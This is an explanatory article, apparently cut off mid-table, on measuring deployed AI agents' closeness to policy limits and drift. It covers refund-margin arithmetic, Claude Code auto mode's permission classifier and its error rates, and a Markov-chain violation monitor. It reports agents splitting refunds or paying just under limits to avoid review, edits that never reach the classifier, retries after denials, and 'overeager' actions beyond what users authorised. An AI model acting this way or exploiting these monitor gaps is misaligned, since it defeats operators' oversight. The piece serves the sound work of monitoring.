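# Detecting drift and closeness to policy limits in deployed AI agents

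## What near-limit actions and drift are, and how they are measured

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose, step by step, the actions that carry out a task given in ordinary language. Organisations that run agents set rules for them, such as a ceiling on refunds or a ban on deleting certain files. Near-limit monitoring counts how often an agent's actions come close to breaking one of these rules. Drift detection compares the agent's present behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Operators tend to need both, because a count of near-limit actions means little without an earlier count to compare it with.

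*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's work on a task as a path made of steps, such as consulting the language model, calling a tool or delegating to another agent. A tool call is a request, written by the model, that other software executes, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a customer $80. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides tools into those that fetch data, those that act on other systems and those that pass work to another agent. Kaptein and his co-authors have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Because the same agent can take different paths on two runs of the same task, any description of its behavior has to cover how often it does different things.

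An operator can place a check between the model's request for an action and its execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a run that pauses when the model calls a tool to cancel a customer's order, until a person approves or rejects the call. A denial is a refusal to let an attempted action run, whether it comes from a fixed rule, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) or a person. A violation is an action that breaks a rule and goes through, so an attempted $600 refund that the payment software stops is a denial but not a violation.

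### Numeric, listed and judged limits

A policy limit is a rule that forbids an agent from doing something. Some limits are numerical, such as no refund above $500 or no task longer than 40 steps. Others are lists of forbidden tools, files or recipients. The rest require judgement, such as a rule against using customer data for a purpose the customer would not expect. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), annotators make much the same distinction between listed and judged limits. They use "explicit prohibition" for something the instruction forbids outright and "implicit red line" for a high-risk action that the agent should have confirmed first.

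Even a numeric limit can be measured wrongly if the number is copied into the monitor incorrectly. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system that checks an airline agent's tool calls, compared the system's 48-item checklist with the airline's written policy. Language models had generated and reviewed the checklist, which gave certain passengers three free bags where the policy gives four. An agent that correctly allowed a fourth free bag would therefore break the checklist's limit.

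A deeper problem with judged limits is that two careful readers can disagree about what the rule forbids. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) documents a case from τ³-bench, a set of customer-service tests for agents, in which two tasks depended on the same clause of an airline policy. The maintainers allowed a workaround in one task and required the agent to refuse it in the other, without changing the clause. An agent's distance from a limit can't be measured when the people who set the limit interpret it in conflicting ways.

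### Margins

A margin is how far an action is from breaking a policy limit, on a stated scale. For a numeric limit L and an action of size x, the usual choice is

margin = (L − x) / L

With a limit of $500, a $200 refund has a margin of 0.60 and a $490 refund has a margin of 0.02. An attempted $550 refund has a margin of −0.10, which is negative because the amount is over the limit.

A listed limit offers no such scale for a single action, because a tool is either on the list or off it. A rule about a sequence of actions does allow a measure of distance. Kaptein and his co-authors give the example of an agent that reads confidential records and then emails someone outside the firm. Neither action is forbidden alone. The agent is two steps from a breach before it reads the records and one step away afterwards, so the number of steps left can serve as the margin. *ProbGuard* (2025) replaces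 the step count with a probability. Its monitor learns a statistical model of how the agent moves between states, then computes the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe one.

For a judged limit, the margin comes from a classifier's score. If the classifier blocks everything that scores 0.80 or more, an action that scores 0.75 has a margin of 0.05. This 0.05 is a difference between two scores, not a percentage, even though it looks the same as the margin on a $475 refund. It also depends on where the operator sets the blocking level. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats that as a policy decision, with a more cautious setting for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

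### One margin for a whole sequence

Robotics engineers faced the problem of scoring a sequence some time ago. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the arm always stays ten centimetres from the wall". Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). In 2010, Donzé and Maler described a numerical score for it, called robustness. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin at any point in the sequence. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their scores.

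A positive score means that the sequence kept the rule, and a negative score means that it broke it. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), for example, a movement that satisfies its specification scores 0.1 and one that enters a forbidden region scores −0.05. A score closer to zero means that a smaller change would have reversed the result.

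The same arithmetic works for refunds. Suppose an agent with a $500 refund limit pays out $200, $490 and $350 in one session. The margins are 0.60, 0.02 and 0.30, and the session's margin is the lowest of these, 0.02. If the agent then makes a fourth payment of $525, which the software should have stopped but did not, the margin for both that payment and the session is −0.05. The average of the four margins is still 0.22, which does not reveal the violation.

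The minimum ignores everything except the worst moment, so a session with one refund at $490 scores the same as a session with thirty such refunds. Researchers have proposed alternatives, partly for this reason. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes an average over time. Another alternative, which *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) applies to control, measures the margin in time instead of value, as a count of steps left does. Because these measures differ, a published margin is hard to interpret without its formula.

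An operator cannot simply average margins from different rules. A refund agent might have margins of 0.02 on its dollar limit, 0.30 on a privacy classifier and ten steps on its maximum length. The mean depends on whether the operator writes "ten steps" as 10 or as 0.25 of the permitted 40, and the agent's behavior doesn't determine which is right. Taking the minimum has the same problem. The rules also differ in importance. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles this for vehicles by ranking the rules, so that a large margin on a minor rule cannot offset a violation of a major one. An operator who reports each limit separately does not have to choose common units or rank the rules.

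Robustness is calculated for one sequence at a time, so an operator with thousands of sequences needs a separate operation to count across them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the same limit in a related logic, which can express "an alarm fires within so many steps" but cannot calculate a rate over a rolling window.

### The near-limit rate of a refund agent

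A near-limit action is an action, permitted or blocked, whose margin is below a stated threshold. The near-limit rate is the number of near-limit actions divided by the number of actions the limit applies to.

For example, a shop might let its agent refund up to $500 without a manager's approval. If the agent makes 10,000 refunds in a month and 120 of them are above $475, which is within 5% of the limit, the near-limit rate is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%.

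These near-limit refunds may be proper. Suppose the shop sells a phone for $489, and 110 customers returned theirs and got the full $489 they were owed. An agent that stayed well below the limit would have underpaid them. The same 1.2% could also come from an agent that pays $499 on claims of $620 to avoid waiting for a manager. The count is the same in both cases, so the operator has to compare each refund with the price of the order to tell them apart.

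A count of near-limit actions misses some evasions. An agent that settles a $900 claim with two $450 refunds has a margin of 0.10 on each, which is outside the 5% band. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) names the wider class, in which every step passes its check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. "Cumulative Sum Violation" is one of the four forms it describes.

The rate also depends on the threshold. If the shop counts only refunds within 2% of the limit (above $490), refunds for the phone no longer count and at most ten refunds remain, a rate of 0.1% or less. If it counts everything within 10%, it also includes refunds for anything the shop sells between $450 and $475. None of these thresholds is the correct one, but a threshold close to a popular price will produce a rate that jumps whenever that price changes.

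The choice of denominator matters just as much. If the agent made 80,000 tool calls in the month, most of them lookups, then 120 near-limit refunds are 0.15% of its calls. If only 1,500 refunds were for orders above $400, the same 120 are 8% of the refunds that could plausibly have come close to the limit. Blocked attempts should also be counted. If the agent had also tried 40 refunds above $500 and been denied each time, the rate would be 160 out of 10,040 attempts, or 1.6%.

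Published figures show the same sensitivity. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports a "near miss" rate for agents in simulated customer service. It defines a near miss as a change the agent made to the records without a check the policy requires, in a task that still ended correctly. On the retail tasks, the rate was 59 of 170 calls (34.7%) with the authors' method and 80 of 169 (47.3%) with an updated version of PolicyGuard. These rates are high partly because the denominator contains only successful, record-changing calls in tasks that ended correctly. On the telecom tasks, every system scored 0.0%, but the authors warn that their check saturates there, so the zeros do not show that the systems followed procedure equally well.

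Adding up counts from several rules causes a further problem, because a rule that can fire twenty times in a conversation will outweigh a rule that can fire once, whatever the agent does. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to audit a flight-booking assistant. Most of its checks respond to an event, such as a price quote, but some can respond to every turn in which the assistant leaves something out. Three checks dominated the total until *PROBE* removed duplicates within each policy.

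### Why operators count actions that broke no rule

Operators care about violations, but a well-run agent commits so few that counting them gives little statistical information.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change in violations is due to chance. It tested small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as refunds and file deletions, comparing each model's behaviour after two slightly different histories. Seed-OSS-36B committed no violations in 1,536 episodes with the first history and four in 1,536 with the second. The p-value was 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so more than 3,000 episodes did not settle whether the change in history affected that model. Gemma-4-E4B went from 0 violations to 58,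 but the p-value was still 0.058 because the test treats related episodes as a cluster, and violations concentrated in a few clusters are weaker evidence than the same number spread across many.

Changes are easier to detect in larger counts, as the refund agent shows. If its true rate is one violation a month, it will have two or more in about one month out of four by luck, so a rise from one to two is almost no evidence that anything has changed. But if near-limit refunds rise from 120 to 160, and refunds are independent of one another, chance would produce a gap of that size less than one time in fifty. The shop can then conclude that something changed, but not that violations are on the way, because whether near-limit actions forecast violations is a separate empirical question.

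### Drift and where it comes from

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour compared with a stated baseline, which is an earlier period or reference sample that the operator chooses. Practitioners told Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) that choosing a baseline is an unsolved problem in practice (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* uses "drift" differently, to mean that an agent oversteps its authority little by little within one task. This can happen even if the agent's behaviour stays the same from month to month.

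An agent can drift a long way without violating any rule. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose choice of tools shifted over 300 steps. Medium-risk tools, for writing and sending, made up 20% of its first 50 steps and 70% of its last 50. The check for rule violations never flagged anything, because none of the six tools in the simulation was on the forbidden list. The run shows that this kind of drift is possible but does not measure how common it is.

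When a near-limit rate moves, the cause may lie in any of several places.

| What changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier substitutes a newer language model that is more generous in doubtful cases |
| Instructions | The operator tells the agent to settle complaints at the first contact |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes on past cases and begins to copy its larger refunds |
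| Tools | The order lookup starts to include shipping in the price it returns |
| Tasks | The shop sends the agent electronics returns as well as clothing |
| Users | Customers discover that claims just under $500 go through without a manager |
| Environment | The price of the phone rises from $469 to $489 |
| The limit itself | The shop lowers the limit from $600 to $500, and the margin on a $489 refund falls from 0.19 to 0.02 |

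An agent's standing instructions can have a large effect on how often it breaks policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents broke organisational policy in 286 of 300 risky cases. The number fell to 122 after general rules were added to their standing instructions. An operator who edits those instructions should therefore expect the figures from before and after the edit to form separate series.

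An agent's behavior also depends on what happened earlier in the session. The model that Tian and colleagues found most affected kept its restrictions in 94.5% of episodes when an earlier item was ordinary, but in 47.1% when the earlier item resembled a forbidden one and somebody had properly lifted the restriction. The model's weights and instructions were the same in both conditions. An effect that ends with the session is not drift under the definition above, but it becomes drift if the operator moves to longer sessions or if such exceptions become more common in the work.

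An agent's near-limit rate can rise because its tasks, users or environment change, even if it would treat any given claim exactly as it did before. The rate can also rise because the limit changes, even if the refunds are identical. Most operators run more than one agent, and the rate they track covers the agent population, which is all the agents they run in a period, with their models, settings, tools, users and tasks. Suppose a clothing agent has a near-limit rate of 1% and a furniture agent has a rate of 5%. If furniture grows from a tenth of the refunds to half, the combined rate rises from 1.4% to 3%, even though neither agent has changed.

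### Errors in the monitor

For judged limits, the classifier that does the measuring can also change. Suppose it examines 10,000 actions, of which 9,900 are acceptable and 100 are not. Its false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Its miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through, here 15 of 100, or 15%. Rates that sound reasonable can still give an operator mostly false alerts. In this example, the classifier flags 198 acceptable actions and 85 unacceptable ones, so about 70% of its 283 alerts are false.

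Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier gives 200 actions a 0.7 probability of being violations, and 140 of them turn out to be violations, it is well calibrated at that level. Kaptein and colleagues want policy scores to be calibrated, but concede that the scores in their own reference implementation are severity ratings that nobody has tested against actual violation rates. Such a test needs a large set of past cases that people have labeled as violations or non-violations, which they say does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Until it does, reviewers may be able to use a margin of 0.05 on a classifier's score to rank an action for review, but not to estimate how likely the action was to be a violation.

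Updating the classifier can also make an agent appear to drift when its behavior hasn't changed. If the false positive rate in the example rises from 2% to 3%, the number of flagged actions rises from 283 to 382, an increase of 35%.

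## Claude Code's permission classifier: what a denial rate shows

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks the developer to approve most of these actions first. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or denies actions in the developer's place. Using auto mode produces a record of denials, and Anthropic has published estimates of how often the classifier blocks harmless actions and allows dangerous ones. An operator can combine the record with these estimates to work out how much of a denial rate comes from the agent and how much from the classifier.

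### How auto mode decides on a tool call

Claude Code handles each tool call in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. For example, a rule that allows the project's test command lets that command run immediately. Auto mode suspends any rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code. Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review, except for edits to a few protected files such as the agent's own settings. The classifier reviews the remaining calls, which are mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to other computers.

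Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits are exempt because developers can review them later through version control, the system that records every change to the code. The exemption also means some harmful actions can never produce a denial. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent deliberately ambiguous clean-up tasks in simulated environments. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file that held the records instead, and more than a third of the actions that changed anything never reached the classifier.

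The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, and it is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final answer. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some actions that it should have blocked, so the miss rate on dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

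The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds tool outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

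More than twenty plain-English rules describe what the classifier should block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. A user can lift many of these rules by asking for the specific action. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to force-push (overwrite the shared history of the code), but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Applying these rules takes judgment, and the classifier returns a verdict without indicating how close the action came to the limit. The closest equivalent to a near-limit action is a call that the first stage flags and the second clears, as happened with about 8% of the harmless calls in Anthropic's test. Claude Code's list of recent denials leaves these calls out, so a denial rate does not show how often an agent comes close to a limit.

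When the classifier denies an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total resets only after it causes a pause. In March, a run with no user present ended at either limit. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, such a run continued without the denied action, so its log can now contain more than twenty denials.

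If false positives were independent, they would seldom reach these limits on their own. At 0.4% per call, twenty of them would take about 5,000 calls on average, and any given three calls in a row would all be false positives about once in 16 million. But an agent wrongly blocked from uploading to the company's own storage will probably try something similar next, and the classifier will still lack the same information. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about their infrastructure. Persistent retrying can also be a warning sign, so someone has to read the denied calls to find out whether the problem lies with the classifier or the agent.

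### What the March 2026 tests measured

The classifier wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents (0.4%), and let through about nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%). Anthropic calls these 52 actions "overeager" because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

With only 52 cases, sampling error is large. The 95% interval, meaning the range of true rates that fits the result reasonably well, runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier might miss one dangerous action in eleven, or three in ten. For the false positive rate the interval is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%. (The first stage's 6.6% does not match any whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged repeated runs, which this interval ignores.)

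Anthropic took the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later review had flagged it. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to decide what input the classifier should receive, and systems tend to do better on cases their designers consulted than on new ones. Both facts suggest that the true miss rate on this kind of work is above 17%, but they don't show by how much.

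In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already listed unclear user intent as one reason the classifier might allow a risky action.

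A miss rate therefore depends on how clearly users say what they want, as well as on the classifier. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The classifier missed most of the dangerous actions that it examined, and it blocked a far larger share of the harmless ones than in Anthropic's test. The researchers attribute the gap to the different workload and do not treat it as contradicting Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic's miss rate also varies with the type of action, and was only 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

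### The classifier against human reviewers

Without the classifier, a person has to review the permission prompts, and people miss things too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of them, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the testers or only the classifier caught, and the rest of this table follows from those counts.

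| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

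The March test probably contained too few of the dangerous actions that the classifier misses, because it relied on actions that someone had noticed. The table shows that testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database, one that live services depend on, counts as a 7. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions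 in auto mode.

Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they can differ even if the risk per session is the same. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contain serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more activity, the share is 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in either mode.

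Auto mode was also not yet the default, so the users who chose it may have had different work from those who did not. Anthropic does not report how often the grading model agreed with human graders. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default on several plans, and it decided which comparisons to publish. The tester study is better evidence than the flagged sessions, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands and an outside company recorded the testers' decisions.

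### Correcting a denial rate for classifier error

An operator who counts denials usually wants to know how many of the agent's attempts were really unacceptable. Let p be the share of classified actions that are unacceptable, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. The classifier denies a share 1 − m of the unacceptable actions and a share f of the acceptable ones, so the expected denial rate is

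q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as those used in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The correction works only if the classifier does better than chance, which keeps the denominator above zero.

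Suppose an operator finds 50 denials among 10,000 classified actions, so the denial rate q is 0.5%. With Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% and false-negative rate of 17%, the share of unacceptable actions p is 0.001 / 0.826, or about 0.12%. That is about 12 unacceptable actions, of which the classifier denied ten and allowed two. The other 40 denials were false positives. An operator who took the denial rate as the share of unacceptable actions would overstate that share about fourfold.

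The estimate is fragile because it depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the true false positive rate is 0.5%, the top of the interval from Anthropic's test, then p is zero and every denial was a mistake. If it is 0.3%, p doubles to 0.24%. The miss rate matters much less, even though Anthropic's test measured it far less precisely. Raising it from 9% to 30% increases p only from 0.11% to 0.14%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that combines all these uncertainties. Here it runs from zero to just under 0.4%.

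Reading the 50 denials would give a better answer. If a person judges ten of them justified, the operator can divide ten by 0.83 to estimate about 12 unacceptable actions. This method doesn't require the false positive rate.

The formula can also produce a negative p, which is impossible. A denial rate of 0.3%, for example, would give a p of −0.12%. This can happen by chance, or because Anthropic's false positive rate is higher than the actual rate on this operator's work.

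Comparing two periods or two models is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the use of a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the scores of two models. On a set of biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. In the study's worst case, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

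An operator can make the same mistake after changing the agent's model. Suppose the new model writes longer commands, which raise the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.6%, while the share of unacceptable actions stays at 0.12%. The denial rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. If the operator corrects it with the old false positive rate, the estimate of p is 0.36%, three times the true share.

### Denials per session

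Some operators count sessions instead of actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's site, reports that a team at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, found at least one denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks.

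False positives alone could produce the same figure. The chance of at least one false positive in n harmless calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.4% and no agent attempts anything unacceptable, a Gusto session that sends 26 calls to the classifier still has about a 10% chance of containing at least one denial. For a session with 100 calls, the chance is 33%.

This does not show that Gusto's denials were mistakes, because the denominators may not match. Vorwerck doesn't give the number of calls per session. Anthropic says that most actions skip the classifier, but does not specify whether its 10,000 calls include the file reads and project edits that do. Anthropic's figure also comes from its own employees' work and an earlier version of the classifier. False positives also tend to cluster. If one misunderstanding causes five denials in a single session, the share of sessions with a denial is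 lower than the formula predicts.

The denial rate per session also rises as sessions get longer. If an agent's sessions grow from 26 classified calls to 52, the chance of at least one false denial in a session rises from 10% to 19%, even though no single call is riskier. Auto mode encourages longer sessions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

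Dividing denials by classified calls avoids this problem, if the operator can count both. The operator can count denials by having Claude Code run a program each time the classifier denies an action. Allowed calls have to be logged separately, and their number will change when users add or remove allow rules. Some denials don't reflect a judgement by the classifier. For instance, Anthropic says that if the classifier's answer is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action but leaves it off the list of recent denials. Counting every refused call will therefore give a higher number than counting the entries on that list.

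### Reviewers and classifiers that change

In the tester study, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands a month. Reviewers would deny about 170 if they saw them all early in a session, but only about 50 if they saw them all after 50 or more prompts. An operator who looked only at the denials would think the agent had improved.

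Fatigue probably explains the decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so the late group may contain more of them unless the command's position was random. Anthropic does not report whether it was.

Anthropic's figures for real users also have several possible explanations. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in its March account and 97% in its August account, so the share of refusals more than halved. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or users' settings may have filtered the prompts differently. The approval rate does not show which of these explains the change. However, users do not approve everything they see, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

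A classifier's developer can change both its model and its rules. In March the auto mode classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by September the default was Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic can also switch the model from its own servers, without an update on the user's computer. The rules have become looser in some places and stricter in others. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the classifier blocked every direct push to the default branch (an upload to the main copy of the code), but later versions allow routine pushes. In version 2.1.200, the classifier began to block the removal of tests that guard security.

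When an agent often pushes to the default branch, a single rule can account for most of its denials. If 100 of a team's 10,000 classified actions each month are such pushes, and the classifier denies 50 other actions, the denial rate falls from 1.5% before the update to 0.5% after it, because the pushes are no longer denied.

Changes to the project's CLAUDE.md file can affect the agent and the classifier at once, because both read it. If a team writes "never force push" there, the agent should attempt it less often and the classifier should block it more often, so the number of denials could rise or fall. Since version 2.1.208, the agent in most sessions receives a fixed message after a denial instead of a written reason. This may change what it tries next, and therefore how many more denials it gets.

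### Rescoring a frozen sample

An operator can distinguish a change in the classifier from a change in the agent by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored actions. Because the actions are identical, neither the agent nor its work can cause a difference between the two results.

Suppose an operator stores 10,000 classified actions from June. The old version of the classifier denied 50 of them (0.5%), and the new version denies 80 when it rescores them (0.8%). In September, the new version denies 90 of 10,000 live actions (0.9%). The denial rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points since June, and 0.3 points of that rise came from the change of classifier. The other 0.1 might come from the agent, its tasks or its users, but chance could easily produce the difference between 80 and 90 denials.

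Rescoring also shows which verdicts changed. The net increase of 30 denials might come from 40 actions that only the new version denied and 10 that only the old version denied. People can read those 50 actions and decide which version was right on each, without labelling the other 9,950. Since a language model can give different verdicts on identical input, the operator should run the old version twice on the same actions to see how many verdicts change even when the version doesn't.

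Fiedler notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends rerunning a human-labelled set whenever the judge changes. The labels also give the operator a new false positive rate and miss rate for the correction formula. A random sample is poor for estimating the miss rate because 10,000 actions contain only about 12 unacceptable ones if p is 0.12%. The operator needs a separate collection of known dangerous actions, like Anthropic's 52. When the operator can label only a limited number of cases, Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first and using the judge's error rates on it to decide how many acceptable and unacceptable cases to add.

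The stored records must include everything the classifier receives. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. An operator who kept only messages and commands cannot supply that result later, so some verdicts may differ just because it is missing.

A frozen sample also becomes less representative as the work changes. Version 2.1.257 added a rule against requesting credentials from the cloud machine the agent runs on. A sample from a period when no agent tried this would show no effect from the rule. The operator can freeze a new sample at each major update and score it with the outgoing version while that version is still available.

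Rescoring works less well with human reviewers, who may remember a command from last time. An operator can instead plant fake dangerous commands at random points in reviewers' sessions, as the tester study did once per session, and track the share they catch.

Customers who use a vendor's classifier may be unable to rescore stored actions. The commands that Anthropic documents for auto mode print, review and reset the rules, but none submits a stored action for a verdict. Customers also cannot bring back a classifier model that Anthropic has replaced. They can record the Claude Code version with every denial, start a new baseline when the version changes, and have people read a sample of denials from before and after the change. However, the version number would not change if Anthropic changed the model on its servers.

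## Predicting a violation within a single task

A permission classifier evaluates the next action, but some violations build up over several actions. For example, an agent might read confidential records and then email someone outside the firm. *SafetyDrift* describes a monitor that estimates, after every step, how likely the agent is to commit a violation within the next few steps.

### From tool calls to risk levels

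The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Data sensitivity and tool power can only rise during a run, so a password the agent has read still counts after it moves on to harmless data. Five grades of data, four of tools and three of reversibility make 60 combinations. Twelve rules sort these into five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated.

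An agent that reads a sensitive customer record moves to Mild. If it then runs code, it moves to Elevated. If it sends an email, which it cannot take back, it moves to Violated. The same email from an agent that had read only internal documents would count as Mild.

The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, about nine times each, producing 357 traces (records of a run) with an average of 8.3 steps. They labelled 85% of the steps using fixed rules based on the tool's name and the file's sensitivity, and used the model Claude Haiku to label the rest. They set aside 72 traces for testing and used the other 285 to count how often the agent moved from one level to another.

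| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

### Calculating the risk over five steps

This table defines a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. The chain is absorbing because a trace that enters Violated never leaves it.

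The five-step risk is easiest to calculate from Critical, where an agent has a 93% chance of avoiding a violation at each step. Its chance of avoiding one for all five steps is 0.93⁵, or 69.6%, so the risk is 30.4%. *SafetyDrift* gives 29.5%, a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published table.

Mild takes more bookkeeping, because an agent can reach Violated directly or by way of the levels in between. Imagine 1,000 runs that start at Mild. After one step, 740 are still there, 130 are at Elevated and 130 have committed a violation. At the second step, 13% of the 740 and 7% of the 130 also commit a violation, which adds about 105. Repeating the calculation gives these numbers:

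| Steps taken | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 2 | 548 | 201 | 16 | 235 |
| 3 | 405 | 234 | 39 | 322 |
| 4 | 300 | 243 | 64 | 393 |
| 5 | 222 | 235 | 89 | 454 |

The five-step risk from Mild is therefore about 45%, compared with 46.3% in the paper. An operator can calculate these figures in advance, so the monitor only has to look them up while it runs. The researchers report that a lookup takes less than a microsecond, while asking a language model takes more than half a second.

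The chain also gives the average number of steps before a violation. If Q is the part of the table that leaves out Violated, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

gives the average number of visits to each level, and adding up a row of N gives the average time to a violation from that starting level. With the rounded figures, this is about 14 steps from Safe and 11 from Mild. Both are longer than the average trace, so many agents finish first.

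The chain cannot represent an agent finishing its task. Every path through it ends at Violated, so *SafetyDrift* concludes that any agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually violate safety. In the experiment, however, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation. If an agent at Critical had a 7% chance of a violation at each step, a 10% chance of finishing and an 83% chance of carrying on, its chance of ever committing a violation would be 7/17, or 41%, instead of 100%. The researchers acknowledge that real agents complete tasks and stop, which is why they prefer the five-step figure. But that figure assumes that five steps remain, and an agent at Critical with two steps left has a risk of about 14%.

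### Points of no return

An agent at Mild is in more danger than one at Critical. The researchers explain this seemingly odd result by the mix of tasks. Mild occurs disproportionately in research and communication tasks, which all ended in violations, while Critical occurs in every kind of task. Because the risk level partly reflected the type of task, they also fitted a separate chain to each of their four task categories.

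| Category | Traces | Traces with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
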